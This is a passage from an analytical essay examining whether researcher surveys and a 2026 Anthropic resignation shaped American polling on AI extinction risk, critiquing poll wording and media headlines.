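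Respondents also could not answer "not sure" to these predictions. On the previous question, where they could, 13% did, and 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 5% of respondents must therefore have thought AI likely to destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative.

The poll is decent evidence that many Americans are uneasy about where AI is going, but it gives little support to Android Central's headline that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day".

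### Concern before September 2026

A single poll can't show whether the researcher surveys changed anyone's mind, so a question that YouGov has repeated over several years is more useful. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction.

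The share who were concerned had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, which reported on a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults conducted between 27 November and 3 December. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, it was 49%. Concern then rose again, and YouGov's next report on the question showed a higher share than in March 2025.

AI Impacts released its 2023 results between the first two of these polls, and its press release put the 5% median in the headline. Concern fell ten points over the period, so if the coverage in January 2024 frightened the public, the effect was too small or too brief to prevent the fall. This doesn't prove that the coverage had no effect. Concern might have fallen further without it, and the 2023 figure came from a very short poll taken when AI was new and startling news. YouGov also didn't ask whether people had heard of the researchers'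 estimate. Still, concern was lower at the end of the year in which the estimate got the most attention, which counts against the view that it alarmed the public.

The political pattern of the later rise also makes the surveys an unlikely cause. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The researchers' published median was 5% throughout, so it can't by itself explain why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not.

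### A resignation and a reply

In September 2026, estimates of extinction risk suddenly reached a far larger audience. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

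Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within a day that he agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Despite its efforts, he wrote, the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, though fewer people saw it, because views count each time a post appears on a screen. Others in the field soon backed the warning. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who had joined the company's board that week. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

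On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace their progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and was more worried about losing the AI race. He later called such fears a hoax. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they had announced before Coxon resigned.

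The press barely mentioned the surveys of researchers. Axios published two articles that week on the odds of extinction, and both listed famous individuals' estimates without mentioning any of the surveys. The second said that there was "no scientific way" to determine the odds and that insiders therefore use p(doom). Shendruk quoted the ESPAI paper that month, but only to argue against trusting Hubinger's number.

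Readers of the Axios articles would have had no way to tell that Hubinger's view was atypical. Spread evenly, the 5% median for the next hundred years comes to about 0.5% per decade, and Hubinger's figure is around twenty times as high. An even spread is only a rough assumption, since the danger presumably depends on when very advanced AI arrives. Still, the comparison would have shown readers how unusual the estimate was, which a list of celebrity estimates could not.

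### Why one insider was bigger news than thousands of researchers

AI Impacts first published a 5% median in 2017, more than nine years before Hubinger's post. Hinton, Musk and Amodei, all much better known than Hubinger, had also already given figures as high as 20% or 25%, and none of their estimates had drawn a reaction on this scale. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that his post got more attention than the survey because he gave a bigger number and signed his name to it.

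The resignation is a more promising explanation. Coxon's post, which got 110 million views, was striking because it made an accusation against two employers. Someone else gave the probability afterwards. Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. That is a reasonable judgement by journalists who watched it happen, but nobody can say how many views came before his reply and how many because of it.

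Readers may also have trusted Coxon because he gave up a job to speak, though this is conjecture. On a related point, pollsters asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone are sincere. About half of Americans thought these leaders believed their warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It is more natural to suspect marketing from a chief executive preparing to sell shares than from an employee who quits, but the pollsters didn't ask about the two separately.

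A headline can also present an insider's estimate as an admission, which it can't do with a median from 1,321 anonymous conference authors. The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, attributed the figure to the researcher, but the page title shown in the browser tab was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". Because people admit facts they have been hiding, the word "admits" made Hubinger's guess read like a disclosure, as though Anthropic had measured the risk and kept the result quiet.

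Timing probably mattered as well. Americans had turned against AI before Coxon was widely known. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Semafor reported a similar shift in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. AI had also become much more capable, which made a warning about superintelligence easier to believe than in 2017, when journalists covering the same survey wrote about truck drivers. The polls show only that negative opinion came before the story, so it is still an inference that it helped the story spread.

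The median also never changed, which gave editors little new to report. AI Impacts got headlines in January 2024, when it announced a new survey, so anonymity and statistics don't rule out coverage, though they may limit how long it lasts.

### The polls that followed

Several pollsters began surveys within three weeks of the resignation. The table shows their main questions about the threat to humanity alongside the one from October 2025.

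| Poll | When | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | very or somewhat likely that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| Public First for *Politico* | 13–15 September 2026 | at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | released 30 September 2026 | very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

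The figures rise steeply from one row to the next, but the wording also gets weaker. Someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without thinking that it "will destroy humanity". SmarterArticles cited the *Politico* poll when it wrote that "the belief rose on cue" after the September warnings, but that poll used new wording and had no earlier wave, so it can't show a rise.

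Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for *Politico*. Of these, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reaches the majority in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* only by counting all three groups. People who describe a risk as moderate are not obviously terrified, and without them the share drops to 37%.

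Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated an older question and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as the 55% in March. The most talked-about extinction warning yet had no visible effect on that measure. It may have changed beliefs about extinction, but Quinnipiac has no March figure for those.

Even at the end of that month, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents said humans using AI to do harm concerned them more than autonomous AI agents did, while 33% said the opposite. The researchers in the University College London survey had answered similarly two years earlier, with far more naming misuse than loss of control.

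*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

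Fear of extinction is only one reason to say AI is moving too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A truck driver who had never heard of p(doom) would still have good reason to answer "too fast", because AI could threaten their job.

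The share of people who want AI development to stop depends on the choices a poll offers. *Politico*'s poll found that 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. In that poll, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many of those who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll might have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

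### Does a low figure make people complacent?

Some outlets presented the 5% figure as good news, so people who worry about AI have reason to fear that "only 5%" will reassure the public. But the articles don't show how readers reacted.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* offers some indirect evidence that the public isn't complacent about extinction in any ordinary sense. Its participants wanted society to do far more to prevent extinction, even though they didn't make it the top priority.

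The effect of the 5% figure probably depends on what a person already believed. It would be a relief to someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, as 17% told *Politico*'s pollsters, but might seem shockingly high to someone who had dismissed the idea as science fiction. If there are many readers of both kinds, the average effect could be close to zero even though the figure had changed many people's views.

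This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could show randomly chosen groups the 5% median, the 16% mean or no figure at all, and then ask how worried they were and what they wanted the government to do. The September polls can't replace this test because they didn't compare people who saw the researchers' estimate with a matching group who didn't.

### Does an alarming figure distract people or make them give up?

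The opposite fear is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Tim van Erven expressed this fear when he called vague ideas about doom a smokescreen. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

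The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than extinction did. At least within a single survey, more concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but not against a more careful version. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could crowd out other subjects in both without changing what any reader worries about. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the subject of the headlines, not the size of a probability, so their results don't show whether 5% would have a different effect from Hubinger's 10%.

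A separate fear is that people who believe the warnings will conclude that nothing can be done. SmarterArticles argues that belief in extinction has produced almost no action. Its best example is a march in London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. It also notes that AI was not among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey the following month.

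Both examples came months before the September warnings, so neither shows what effect the warnings had. AI is absent from Gallup's results because Gallup left it off the list of worries that respondents rated. The small turnout suggests that few people felt strongly enough to march, but people stay home for reasons besides despair, such as doubting the danger, disliking protests or not hearing about the event.

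Support for regulation is some evidence against widespread fatalism. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who had given up would have little reason to care about safety standards, though agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Individual respondents can sound more resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator* and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

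To show that extinction warnings cause fatalism, a researcher would have to find that people who had seen one were less willing to write to a politician, sign a petition or support a law than similar people who hadn't. Quotations from worried truck drivers and counts of marchers can't show this.
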